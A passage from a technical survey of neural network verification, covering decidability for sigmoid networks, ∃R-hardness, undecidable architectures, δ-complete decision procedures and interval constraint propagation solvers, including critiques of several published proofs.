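At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, and their sum is −0.6931, which is ln 0.5. For x ≥ 1 the logarithm is NLReLU(x − 1). The query doesn't need an inverse sigmoid unit, because it applies an ordinary sigmoid to an unknown input a and requires the output to be x, which forces a = σ⁻¹(x).

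Logarithms can then express multiplication, because for positive a and b, c = a·b is equivalent to ln c = ln a + ln b. Negative numbers and 0 are separate cases. Logarithms can also express the exponential function, since y = eˣ is equivalent to x = ln y.

Another difficulty is that a statement in Tarski's problem may contain "for every", while a verification query only asks whether a suitable input exists. Wilkie proved that each such statement has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no general way to compute it. They therefore replace eˣ with exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that a program can rewrite every statement about this function using only "there is", and that a decision procedure for arithmetic with it would yield one for arithmetic with eˣ.

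The queries this construction produces are unusual because they consist largely of exact equations. A second theorem by Isac and colleagues turns any property made of linear inequalities into a condition on a single output. For an equation f = g, the output is −|f − g|, and the condition is that it reaches 0. The corresponding margin, F = |f − g|, is never negative, so a violation exists only where the margin is exactly 0. The inputs also range over all real numbers, whereas a robustness query has a bounded region. The equivalence therefore does not show that a typical robustness query is as hard as Tarski's problem. Allowing a fixed error in the output makes the question NP-complete and therefore decidable.

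### Is the fourth activation necessary?

Hardly anyone uses NLReLU in practice, so it matters whether the proof works without it. Isac and colleagues left this open. The Nelson–Oppen method, the standard way to combine decision procedures for two theories, requires that the theories share no symbols, but here both would contain addition and order. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes still include NLReLU in the statement of the equivalence.

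Tanh, by contrast, adds nothing to sigmoid, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. The open question is therefore about sigmoid alone, and a short calculation suggests that sigmoid may be enough. Take three sigmoid units with inputs a, b and a − b. Call the first output x, require the second to be (1 + x)/2, and call the third y. Then:

a = ln(x/(1 − x))
b = ln((1 + x)/(1 − x))
a − b = ln(x/(1 + x))
y = σ(a − b) = x/(1 + 2x)

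Therefore, 1 − 2y = 1/(1 + 2x). At x = 0.5, for example, y is 1/4 and both sides are 1/2. As x runs from 0 to 1, 1 + 2x runs from 1 to 3, so three sigmoids and some linear equations produce the reciprocal of any number between 1 and 3.

We can get squares from reciprocals using the identity 1/u − 1/(u + 1) = 1/(u² + u), and products from squares using a·b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. Products then let us define the exponential function, since eˣ = y/(1 − y) for y = σ(x). This sketch works only for numbers in a bounded range, so a full proof would also have to handle arbitrarily large numbers, perhaps by writing each one as a quotient of two small ones.

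*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* proves that training networks with a given activation is equivalent to deciding whether a system of real equations and inequalities using that function has a solution. For sigmoid, this is the existential theory of real arithmetic with the exponential function. Training, unlike verification, treats the weights as unknown, so a unit can multiply an unknown weight by an unknown value, and sigmoid networks need no extra help to express products.

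### Networks with one hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues also proved a result that does not depend on Schanuel's conjecture. It covers sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, where the input region is a box and the output property is written in real arithmetic.

The proof replaces each input by an exponential. Suppose a network has one input x in [0, 3] and two hidden units, σ(x/2) and σ(x/3 + 1). Let w = e^(−x/6). Then

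σ(x/2) = 1/(1 + w³)
σ(x/3 + 1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹·w²)

and w ranges over the interval from e^(−1/2) to 1. The variable x has disappeared. Once we multiply out the denominators, the query is a question about polynomials in w, which Tarski's algorithm can decide if it can calculate with the constants e⁻¹ and e^(−1/2).

The theorem assumes that e to the power of each hidden bias is rational, and that the same holds for each endpoint of the box after scaling. But e to the power of a non-zero rational number is always irrational. Taken literally, the theorem therefore excludes every network with a non-zero rational hidden bias and every box with a non-zero rational endpoint.

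Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can make them satisfy it. But this produces a different network, and in the zero-margin case an arbitrarily small change can reverse the answer.

A better way to remove the assumption works when all the parameters are fractions. Every constant that appears is then a power of a single number, which in the example is c = e^(−1/2), since e⁻¹ = c². Tarski's algorithm reduces the query to finding the signs of finitely many polynomials in c with whole-number coefficients. In 1873 Charles Hermite proved that e is *transcendental*, which means that it is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with such coefficients, and the same follows for c. So unless a polynomial's coefficients are all 0, its value at c is non-zero, and a program can find the sign by calculating enough digits. One-hidden-layer queries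 on boxes with fractional endpoints are therefore decidable.

With two hidden layers, the substitution no longer works. The second layer contains terms such as e^(−1/(1 + w³)), and no change of variable turns both w and this term into polynomials. Hermite's theorem deals with powers of e, but these exponents themselves contain exponentials, as in eᵉ, so Schanuel's conjecture would be needed.

The conditions allowed on the inputs and outputs matter as well as depth. The box keeps the inputs independent of one another, and the property mentions only the outputs. *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) shows that without these limits, a single hidden layer can express any system of linear conditions and equations y = f(x), including those that describe a deep network. The construction gives every intermediate value its own input, passes some inputs unchanged through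 identity units, and uses linear conditions on the inputs and outputs to relate these values to one another.

### Decidable but hard: the class ∃R

Some activations lead to verification problems that are decidable but may be harder than ReLU verification. Researchers measure the difficulty of these problems against the *existential theory of the reals*, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃R contains every problem that a program can quickly translate into this one. A problem is *∃R-hard* if every problem in ∃R can be quickly translated into it, and *∃R-complete* if it also belongs to ∃R.

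∃R contains NP, so an ∃R-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. ∃R is itself contained in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in a very long time. Most researchers believe that the three classes are all different, but nobody has proved that any two of them are, so the claim that ∃R-hard problems are strictly harder than those in NP is a conjecture.

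Wurm's 2023 paper sorts activations by how hard it is to find an input in one region whose output lies in another, when linear inequalities describe both regions. The networks may also contain identity units. The last column adds what the results above imply about decidability.

| Activation | Difficulty | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| identity only | polynomial time | yes |
| ReLU and other non-linear functions made of straight pieces | NP-complete | yes |
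| x² and other non-linear polynomials | ∃R-complete | yes |
| eˣ, e^(−x²) | ∃R-hard | if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| sigmoid, tanh | NP-hard | if Schanuel's conjecture holds |

The activation x² is hard because a network that can square can also multiply, by the identity for products used above, and can therefore express any polynomial equation. The exponential function also lets a network multiply, since eᵃ·eᵇ = e^(a+b).

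NP-hardness needs much less. Wurm proves it for every non-linear activation that is continuous on some interval. For sigmoid, consider

g(x) = σ(x) + σ(1 − x) − σ(0) − σ(1).

The function g is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, reaching about 0.014 at x = 1/2. Requiring 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and g(x) = 0 therefore forces x to be 0 or 1, which is what the translation from 3-SAT in the previous section needs.

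The abstract of the 2023 paper claims ∃R-hardness for "various sigmoidal functions". These include the S-shaped arctan but not the standard sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), for which the paper proves only NP-hardness and leaves a better classification open. The reciprocal calculation above suggests that this sigmoid is ∃R-hard as well. The ∃R-complete problem ETR-INV uses only variables between 1/2 and 2 and equations of the forms a + b = c and a·b = 1. Applying the three-sigmoid step twice gives reciprocals of all numbers between 1 and 5, and rescaling then covers the range from 1/2 to 2.

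∃R-hardness can arise even without an activation function. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers networks whose weights are uncertain, for instance because a fault may have altered the memory that stores them. Deciding whether some input and some weights within given ranges produce a bad output is ∃R-complete, even if every unit computes the identity and each weight may vary only within a very narrow range. The hardness again comes from multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown value. With fixed weights, the problem for these identity networks can be solved in polynomial time.

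Hardness results of this kind give a lower bound on difficulty. For polynomial activations there is also an upper bound, because ∃R-complete problems lie in PSPACE, but no upper bound is known for the exponential function. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) says that exact verification with smooth activations "quickly leaves classical complexity classes". This may well be true, but ∃R-hardness doesn't prove it, because PSPACE is a classical class and ∃R could even equal NP.

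### Architectures with undecidable verification

Some verification problems are undecidable for reasons unrelated to smooth activations. In each case, either the size of the model's input or the number of steps it runs for is unbounded.

Graph neural networks take a graph as input, a set of nodes with links between them, and each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2023), Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network that classifies whole graphs, whether some graph leads to a given kind of output. This is because the input graph may have any number of nodes and the network pools information from all of them, so a large enough graph can encode a long computation that the network can check. They also showed that the problem is decidable when the network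 classifies single nodes and the number of neighbours has a fixed limit, because a node's output then depends only on a limited number of nearby nodes.

For transformers, the architecture behind language models, exact answers can fail because the input text has no maximum length. Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange showed in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) that it is undecidable whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one input, if inputs can have any length and the arithmetic is exact. Attention lets each position in the text draw on every other position, so the encoder can compare distant parts of an arbitrarily long input. With fixed-width numbers, the problem becomes decidable in the cases they studied, but it is still very hard.

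Verification can also be undecidable for a feedforward ReLU network of fixed size if a system applies the network repeatedly. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) studies whether a system controlled by a network in a loop ever reaches a target state. This problem is undecidable even with whole-number weights, a single starting state, and a controlled system whose own dynamics are trivial. Three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough to make it undecidable, and so is a single hidden layer if its size is not fixed.

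Bournez and colleagues show how such a loop can imitate any computer program. They store a string of bits in one real number, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A number that starts with the digit 1 then lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. Because of the gap between these ranges, two ReLUs can read the first bit:

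bit = 4·max(0, x − 1/2) − 4·max(0, x − 3/4)

Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the leading digit removes that digit and moves the next one to the front. Most points in a box encode no string, so the construction uses one extra coordinate to flag every input on which it reads an invalid digit.

For such loops with layers only four units wide, the difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is no larger than the length of the query. If the query gives the limit in binary, the limit can be exponentially larger than its written length, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable.

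## What does δ-completeness promise?

Exact verification of a sigmoid network can fail when a margin might be exactly 0. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) changes the question so that a program never has to recognise an exact 0. A δ-complete procedure either proves that a query has no solution or reports that a slightly relaxed version has one. The user can set the size of the relaxation, δ, to any positive fraction. On a bounded region, an algorithm can always give one of these two answers for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks of any depth.

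The idea originated outside neural network research. In a companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point to Flyspeck, a project to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal balls. The proof depends on thousands of inequalities with square roots and arctangents, which the project used numerical methods to prove. The two papers set out what a numerical method can guarantee when its results are approximate.

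Zuliani's *Nonlinear Real Arithmetic and δ-Satisfiability* lists earlier work that tolerated errors: a 1992 article by Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski, Martin Fränzle's work since 1999 on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and Stefan Ratschan's work since 2001 on solving constraints. Ratschan and two co-authors also proved that certain systems of equations are *quasi-decidable*, which means that a procedure stops whenever small changes to the functions would not change the answer. That procedure may run forever on the remaining systems, while a δ-complete procedure must stop on those too.

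### Bounded queries and computable functions

The theory covers *bounded existential sentences*, which have the form "there are numbers x₁, …, xₙ, each in a given bounded interval, that satisfy some combination of equations and inequalities." For a robustness query on a box, the sentence is "there is an x in the box with F(x) ≤ 0."

The functions in the sentence must be *computable*, which means that a program can calculate f(x) to within any requested error after reading enough digits of x. The definition allows for error because no program can read all the digits of a real number. Addition, multiplication, maximum, the exponential function and sine are computable, and so is any composition of computable functions. The margin of a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh network is such a composition.

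A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 is not computable. If x is 0, every approximation of x also fits numbers on both sides of the jump, so a program can never determine which value to output. For the same reason, every computable function is continuous.

A stronger property holds on a closed and bounded region. For any tolerance, a program can calculate one distance such that any two inputs in the region closer than this distance give outputs that differ by less than the tolerance. For many functions, this distance can simply be the tolerance divided by a *Lipschitz constant*, a number K such that outputs never differ by more than K times the distance between the inputs. The margin of the small network, 1 − 3·max(0, x − 1), has the Lipschitz constant 3.

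### Two answers that can both be true

Gao and colleagues first turn every constraint into an equation. They replace g ≥ 0 with g − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from 0 to some number above the maximum of g. The *δ-weakening* of the query then replaces each equation f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ.

For a robustness query, F(x) ≤ 0 becomes −F(x) − v = 0, which is then weakened to |−F(x) − v| ≤ δ. A suitable v exists exactly when F(x) ≤ δ, so a solution of the weakened query is a *δ-counterexample*, an input in the region whose margin is at most δ. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) omits the extra variable and weakens t ≥ 0 directly to t ≥ −δ, which gives the same condition.

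A procedure is δ-complete if it always stops with one of two correct answers:

- *unsat*: the original query has no solution.
- *δ-sat*: the δ-weakened query has a solution.

Both statements are true when the smallest margin lies above 0 but not above δ, and the procedure may then return either. With δ = 0.01, the three regions of the small network fall into three different cases:

| Smallest margin on the region | Permitted answers | Example |
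|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | δ-sat | C, with margin 0 |
| above 0, at most δ | unsat or δ-sat | B, with margin 0.001 |
| above δ | unsat | A, with margin 0.1 |

The answer "unsat" means that the original query has no solution, with no tolerance involved. A verifier that reports "verified" only after "unsat" is therefore sound, meaning that it never reports "verified" when a violation exists. Only "δ-sat" is ambiguous, because the procedure can return it for both B and C, although B contains no violation.

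The overlap makes the problem solvable. Within it, both answers are acceptable, so a program only needs to approximate the smallest margin. If the correct answer changed at a single value of the margin, the program would have to recognise when the margin equals that value, which is the original difficulty.

Zuliani calls the overlap a grey area and notes that no program can recognise it if the exact problem is undecidable. A program that could recognise it would, together with a δ-complete procedure, decide every query exactly. For a query in the grey area, the exact answer is "unsat". For any other query, only one answer is permitted, so the δ-complete procedure's answer settles the original query. For sigmoid networks, recognising the grey area would therefore solve the exact problem, which remains open.

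Gao and colleagues argue that the ambiguity does little harm, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This is convincing if δ stands for uncertainty in a physical quantity, such as a car's braking force, but less so for a classifier. If the required class leads by 0.005 everywhere in the region, the network classifies every input there correctly, and a perturbation of the margin by 0.01 need not correspond to any possible change to the image.

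### Why a finite grid is enough

Gao and colleagues prove that δ-complete procedures exist by describing one. For a robustness query on a closed box, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a distance ε such that F changes by less than δ/4 between any two inputs that are less than ε apart.
2. Choose a finite grid of points such that every input in the box is less than ε away from a grid point.
3. At each grid point a, calculate a fraction that differs from F(a) by less than δ/8.
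4. If this fraction is below δ/2 at some grid point, answer "δ-sat". Otherwise, answer "unsat".

Every step ends, because the grid is finite and the last step only compares fractions.

Suppose a grid point a passes the test in step 4. The calculated value is below δ/2 and the error is below δ/8, so

F(a) < δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8.

This is less than δ, so a is a δ-counterexample and "δ-sat" is correct.

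Now suppose no grid point passes. Then F(a) > δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8 at every grid point. Any input x in the box has a grid point a less than ε away, and F changes by less than δ/4 between them. Therefore

F(x) > 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8.

The margin is above δ/8 on the whole box, including between the grid points, so "unsat" is correct.

The original proof works with equations f = 0, so it applies the same test to |f|. If a query joins several constraints with "and" and "or", the procedure tests the whole combination at each grid point. If the combination fails at a point, some required part is violated there by at least 3δ/8. That part is violated by more than δ/8 at every nearby input, so none of those inputs is a solution either. The gap between 5δ/8 and δ is useful when the region excludes its boundary. A grid point on the boundary may pass the test without belonging to the region, but because of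 the gap and continuity, some point just inside also has a value below δ.

The proof uses continuity to draw conclusions about the inputs between grid points. If F could jump, checking the grid points could miss a violation between them. The proof uses boundedness twice, to keep the grid finite and to get one distance ε that works across the whole region. The function x², for example, has no such distance on the real line, because it gets steeper without limit.

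In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao and colleagues show that the general problem stays undecidable if one drops either the bounds on the variables or the tolerance. To see why the tolerance matters, take any computer program and let c be 2⁻ᵗ if the program stops at step t and 0 if it never stops. c is computable, because running the program for i steps gives c to within 2⁻ⁱ. But deciding whether c = 0 means deciding whether the program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. With δ = 0.01, running the program for six steps is enough. If it has stopped by then, c is not 0. If it is still running, c is at most 2⁻⁷, below 0.01, so "δ-sat" is correct.

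### The size of the grid

For the small network with δ = 0.01, the margin must change by less than δ/4 = 0.0025 between neighbouring points. Its slope is at most 3, so the points must be about 0.0025/3 = 1/1,200 apart. Region C has length 7/3, so it needs about 2,800 points.

The procedure then compares each calculated margin with 0.005. On region A, every calculated value is close to 0.1 or higher, so it returns "unsat". On C, the margin at x = 4/3 is 0, so it returns "δ-sat". On B, the margin at the right-hand end is 0.001, so it again returns "δ-sat", although B contains no violation. The procedure does not always raise a false alarm in the grey area. On [−1, 1.33], the smallest margin is 0.01, so both answers are permitted, but every calculated value is above 0.005 and the procedure returns "unsat".

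More generally, this procedure always proves the property if the smallest margin is at least 5δ/8, and never proves it if that margin is δ/8 or less. Between those values, the answer depends on the rounding and where the grid points lie. The user can force "unsat" on region B by choosing a δ below 0.001, which takes about 28,000 points or more.

The grid also grows if the Lipschitz constant is an overestimate. A common way to estimate the constant is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. In the small network, the hidden values change at most 2 times as fast as the input, and the margin changes at most 3 times as fast as the hidden values. This gives an estimate of 6, twice the true constant, and a grid of 5,600 points.

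The number of inputs matters far more. If a box has n inputs and sides of length s, the grid has about (4Ks/δ)ⁿ points. With K = 3, s = 7/3 and δ = 0.01 as before, two inputs need 7.8 million points and five need about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. For the handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each allowed to vary by 0.1 in either direction, the same K and δ give 240 values per pixel and about 10¹⁸⁶⁶ grid points. The grid argument proves that the problem is decidable, but the grid is far too large to use for verification on images. Practical solvers use interval constraint propagation, which can rule out whole boxes at once.

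### How hard is the relaxed problem?

The grid is enormous, but each point has a short description. In the example with 2,800 values per input, 12 binary digits per input are enough to name a point. A grid point that passes the test can therefore serve as the hint that membership in NP requires, because a program can confirm the answer by evaluating the functions at that point. The problem is in NP if the program can calculate the functions in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the number of digits requested.

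The problem is also NP-hard. One can translate a formula of true/false variables into a query by giving each variable a number x, requiring x = 0 or x = 1, and writing "true" as x ≤ 0 and "false" as x ≥ 1. If δ is below 1/2, the weakened conditions x ≤ δ and x ≥ 1 − δ still exclude each other, so weakening never gives a solution to a translated query that had none. A δ-complete procedure would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

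Gao and colleagues conclude that the relaxed problem is NP-complete for a fixed set of functions such as addition, multiplication, the exponential function and sine. They contrast this with exact arithmetic, which is undecidable once sine is included, but part of the difference comes from the bounds on the variables.

The problem becomes harder if the query contains solutions of differential equations, for instance to describe how a vehicle moves. It is then in PSPACE and can be PSPACE-complete, because calculating such a solution may be that hard. The companion paper also allows sentences that alternate between "for every" and "there is". These remain decidable with a tolerance, but each alternation moves the problem up one level in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of classes that starts with NP and lies within PSPACE.

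The NP result assumes that every function in the query belongs to a fixed finite set, which limits how deeply functions can be nested. Without this restriction, quick steps can add up to a slow calculation. For example, starting with 2 and squaring thirty times gives a number with more than a billion binary digits. Gao and colleagues call the restriction technical, because one can always add the required compositions to the set. But a deep network is one long composition, and no finite set can contain every network. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* instead requires that the whole expression be quick to calculate, so one still has to show that networks meet this requirement.

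Bournez and colleagues give the missing argument for networks with common activations. If no layer magnifies an error by more than a factor of K, L layers magnify it by at most Kᴸ. To compensate, a program needs about L·log₂ K extra binary digits, so 100 layers with K = 8 need about 300. The number of extra digits grows in proportion to the depth, and evaluating the network stays fast.

Another way to avoid nesting is to give every hidden unit its own variable and equation. Each equation then contains only one weighted sum or one activation, but the δ-weakening relaxes every equation, not just the final margin. Isac and colleagues consider allowing an error on every unit the more intuitive notion of approximate verification, and leave open how it relates to allowing an error on the output alone.

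### Verifying networks with a tolerance

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete with or without a tolerance. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the exact problem is NP-hard even with a single layer and simple conditions on the inputs and outputs. For sigmoid and tanh networks, no algorithm is known for the exact problem, but the problem with a tolerance is NP-complete.

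*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) gives an early version of this result. It shows how to calculate the smallest and largest values of a function w of the network's output, up to an error ε, given a Lipschitz constant K. For one input, the algorithm runs the network at a few points y, each of which gives the bound w(x) ≥ w(y) − K·|x − y|. Together, these bounds form a sawtooth below the graph of w. The algorithm next runs the network at the sawtooth's lowest point, and repeats this until the smallest value of w found so far is within ε of the sawtooth's minimum. For several inputs, it nests such searches, one per input.

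Ruan and colleagues claim that this problem is NP-complete for all Lipschitz networks. To prove hardness, they build a ReLU network from a 3-SAT formula. Each variable v becomes an input, which counts as true if it is positive. The network calculates max(0, v) for "v" and max(0, −v) for "not v", adds up the three values in each clause, and outputs w, the negative of the smallest sum. This construction shows that w can fall below 0 exactly if the formula has a solution. The paper instead says that the formula has a solution exactly if w cannot reach 0, but w is always 0 when all inputs are 0. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, the minimum of w is at most −1 when the formula has a solution and 0 when it does not. These two cases can still be told apart if the minimum is calculated with an error below 1/2, so the problem remains hard with that tolerance.

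Their argument that the problem is in NP is weaker. They guess which inputs to change and in what order, then run the one-dimensional search for each input and treat the total time as polynomial. But every step of an outer search requires a complete inner search, so the numbers of steps multiply. With 100 steps per search and five inputs, the network would run 10¹⁰ times. Guessing a single grid point, as Gao and colleagues do, avoids the nested search.

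The way the tolerance is stated also matters, because a tolerance helps only if there is a range of outcomes for which either answer is acceptable. Isac and colleagues turn the problem into the yes/no question of whether the largest output over the region is at least −ε. Taken literally, this is an exact query again, because adding ε to the output bias gives a new network for which the question is whether the largest output is at least 0. No known algorithm always answers that question for sigmoid networks.

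Bournez and colleagues build such a range into their definition of *robust verification*. The word "robust" here does not mean that small changes to an input leave the label unchanged. A query consists of a network, an input region, a target region for the output, and a tolerance δ:

- The answer must be "yes" if some input produces an output at distance at most δ from the target.
- The answer must be "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from the target.

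If the closest output is between δ and 2δ away, the definition requires nothing. Computer scientists call this a *promise problem*, because an algorithm has to be right only on queries that meet one of the two conditions.

For verification, the target is the set of bad outputs. Suppose an algorithm for this problem always stops. If it returns "no", the first condition cannot apply, so every output is more than δ from the bad set and the property holds exactly. If it returns "yes", some output is at most 2δ from the bad set but need not be in it. The error is therefore one-sided, as with "unsat" and "δ-sat", but the answer may change from "yes" to "no" at a distance between δ and 2δ instead of between 0 and δ. Distance here is the Euclidean distance between output vectors, so δ is not quite a tolerance on the margin. With two classes, an output with margin F is F/√2 from the nearest tie.

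Robust verification is NP-complete as a promise problem, even for networks with only six units per layer. This holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and any other activation that is continuous and not a polynomial, has a continuous derivative near some point where the derivative is not 0, and can be computed quickly, as can its Lipschitz constants on bounded intervals.

To confirm a "yes", a program takes a proposed input, calculates the output to within δ/4, and accepts if the result is at most 3δ/2 from the target. The program accepts if the true distance is at most δ, because the calculated distance is then at most 5δ/4. It rejects if the true distance is above 2δ, because the calculated distance is then above 7δ/4.

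The hardness proof starts from ReLU networks that have four units per layer and possible outcomes that are far apart. It replaces each ReLU step with a few layers of smooth units that closely approximate it. Four units carry the existing values forward and two more approximate the ReLU, which gives the width of six. The approximation changes the final output by at most δ/4, too little to turn a "yes" into a "no".

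A tolerance does not help when a network runs in a loop with no limit on the number of steps. Bournez and colleagues prove that approximating the smallest output such a loop ever produces is undecidable for any fixed error below 1/4. The grid proof fails because the loop can magnify a difference between two inputs by a factor of 4 with each step of the computer program it simulates, so no single grid spacing is fine enough for every number of steps.

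## How do nonlinear constraint solvers become δ-complete?

The grid procedure examines every part of the region equally finely, even where the margin is far from 0. *Interval constraint propagation* (ICP) avoids much of this work because it can rule out a whole box at once. In their 2012 paper on δ-complete procedures, Gao and colleagues state conditions under which ICP is δ-complete.

### Pruning and splitting boxes

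ICP searches a box for a point that solves a list of equations f = 0. To *prune* a box is to replace it with a smaller one without losing any solutions. The solver keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the whole region, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list.
2. Prune it with each equation in turn until no equation shrinks it any further.
3. If nothing is left of the box, go on to the next one.
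4. If some side is at least ε long, cut the box in two along that side and put both pieces on the list.
5. If every side is shorter than ε, stop and answer "δ-sat".

If the list runs out, the answer is "unsat".

Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y is between 2 and 4, then y² is between 4 and 16, so x − y² is between −15 and −2 and cannot be 0. One pruning step therefore cuts the interval for y down to [0, 2]. *Box-consistent* pruning keeps only the smallest interval that contains every y for which the interval for x − y², with x ranging over [1, 2], includes 0. This leaves y in [1, √2].

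Pruning can't narrow the intervals further, because every remaining value of x and of y belongs to some solution, so the solver has to split. If it halves the interval for x and keeps [1, 1.5], pruning reduces y to [1, 1.225]. After four such splits, the interval for x is 1/16 wide, and pruning alone has made the interval for y narrower than 1/32. With ε = 0.1, the solver would answer "δ-sat".

### Three conditions on pruning

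Gao and colleagues require three things of a pruning method and show what can go wrong without each of them:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Pruning never enlarges a box. | It could return a large box every time, and the solver would never stop. |
| If anything is left of the box, the interval for f on it contains 0. | For x² + 1 = 0, it could shrink [−1, 1] to the single point 1. The solver would answer "δ-sat", although x² + 1 is 2 there. |
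| Pruning never discards a solution. | It could discard every box, and the solver would answer "unsat" to every query. |

They prove that, for any δ, some ε makes the solver δ-complete if and only if pruning meets these conditions. They choose ε so small that f changes by less than δ across any box narrower than ε. If the solver stops at such a box, the interval for f on it contains 0, and they conclude that |f| is below δ everywhere in the box.

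That conclusion would follow if f were 0 somewhere in the box. But the paper's definition of an interval extension allows intervals so wide that they contain 0 even if f never comes close to 0.

The three conditions are not sufficient. In an extreme case, a solver is given x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1], its interval extension always returns the whole real line, and its pruning leaves every box unchanged. It meets the conditions because pruning never enlarges a box or discards a solution, and the interval for x² + 1 always contains 0. The solver halves the region until it reaches a box narrower than ε, then answers "δ-sat". Since x² + 1 is never below 1, this answer is wrong for every δ below 1.

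The "only if" half of the theorem also has a gap. For each condition, the proof gives one pruning method that violates it and for which the solver is not δ-complete, but it doesn't show that the solver fails to be δ-complete for every method that violates a condition. Suppose pruning leaves boxes wider than ε unchanged and discards a narrower box exactly when the interval for f excludes 0. This violates the second condition on wide boxes, but the solver is still δ-complete if the intervals are tight enough, because it splits every wide box anyway.

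### The missing condition

The theorem requires a guarantee that the interval for f narrows as the box does. Suppose the interval is at most c·w wide on any box of width w, for some constant c. If the solver stops at a box narrower than δ/c, the interval for f is narrower than δ. Since this interval contains 0 and every value of f on the box, |f| is below δ throughout the box.

The constant c can be larger than the Lipschitz constant, which is 3 for the margin of the small network. Bounding the two scores separately gives an interval for the margin up to 7 times as wide as the box, so with δ = 0.01 the boxes must be narrower than 0.0014. Under the rule in the proof, the solver could stop at a width of 0.0033, where the interval can be more than 0.02 wide.

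The version of the paper that Gao and colleagues posted in September 2012, after the conference, has no such condition. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013), which extends the method to differential equations, includes one. It requires interval extensions to be *δ-regular*, meaning that their width is at most the larger of δ and c times the width of the box. Allowing a width of δ is useful in practice because rounding can keep an interval from shrinking to a point.

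In *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018), Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao put the requirement on pruning instead. If a box narrower than ε remains after pruning, every point in it must satisfy the constraint up to an error of c·ε, for a fixed constant c. This rules out the counterexample above, because x² + 1 is at least 1 however small the box is. Kong and colleagues attribute the definition to the 2012 paper, but the September 2012 text has only the weaker condition about 0.

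In their description, the solver stops when the box is narrow enough, but in their pseudocode, it stops when the size of f on the box is at most δ. Calculating that size with an interval extension avoids the wrong "δ-sat", but the solver would never stop if the extension always returned the whole real line. The guarantee about width is therefore necessary for correctness in the description and for termination in the pseudocode.

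The gap matters little for ordinary interval arithmetic. Interval bound propagation through a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh network produces intervals that shrink in proportion to the box, apart from rounding. Anderson and colleagues need a corresponding assumption for their network verifier, Charon.

### Combining ICP with a Boolean solver

ICP handles a list of constraints that must all hold, but many queries contain "or". With three classes, for example, class 1 loses if s₀ ≥ s₁ or s₂ ≥ s₁. Solvers for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) handle such queries with DPLL(T), the search method that NeuralSAT uses with linear arithmetic. Gao and colleagues use DPLL(T) with ICP instead.

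The combined method replaces each constraint with a true/false variable. A Boolean solver chooses values that make the whole formula true, and ICP checks the constraints whose variables are true. In the example, the Boolean solver might first choose s₀ ≥ s₁. If ICP returns "unsat", the Boolean solver chooses s₂ ≥ s₁ next. The method returns "δ-sat" as soon as ICP does for one choice, and "unsat" if ICP has ruled out every choice. There are finitely many choices, so the combination is δ-complete if ICP is.

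The formula must not contain "not". The solver then ignores any constraint whose variable is false, so ICP never has to show that a constraint fails. One can always remove "not" beforehand, for instance by rewriting "not f > 0" as −f ≥ 0.

dReal, an open-source solver, implements this method for polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and many others. Its "unsat" answers are only as reliable as its numerical code. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, therefore translate the steps of the solver into a logical proof that a separate program can check. They used such proofs to establish many of the inequalities in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

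### Testing points instead of boxes

The ksmt calculus reaches δ-completeness by testing single points and learning linear constraints from those that fail. In *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints*, Brauße, Korovin and colleagues (2021) divide a query into a linear part, which may contain "or", and a list of non-linear constraints. The method builds a candidate solution by giving each variable in turn a rational value that fits the linear part. If a variable has no value left, the method combines linear constraints into a new one that explains why, and undoes some of its choices.

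If the finished candidate violates a non-linear constraint, ksmt adds a *linearisation*. This is a linear clause that excludes the candidate but no solution of the non-linear constraint. One of the paper's examples asks for x and y with

y ≤ 1/x, y ≥ x/4 + 1, y ≤ 4(x − 1).

The search runs as follows:

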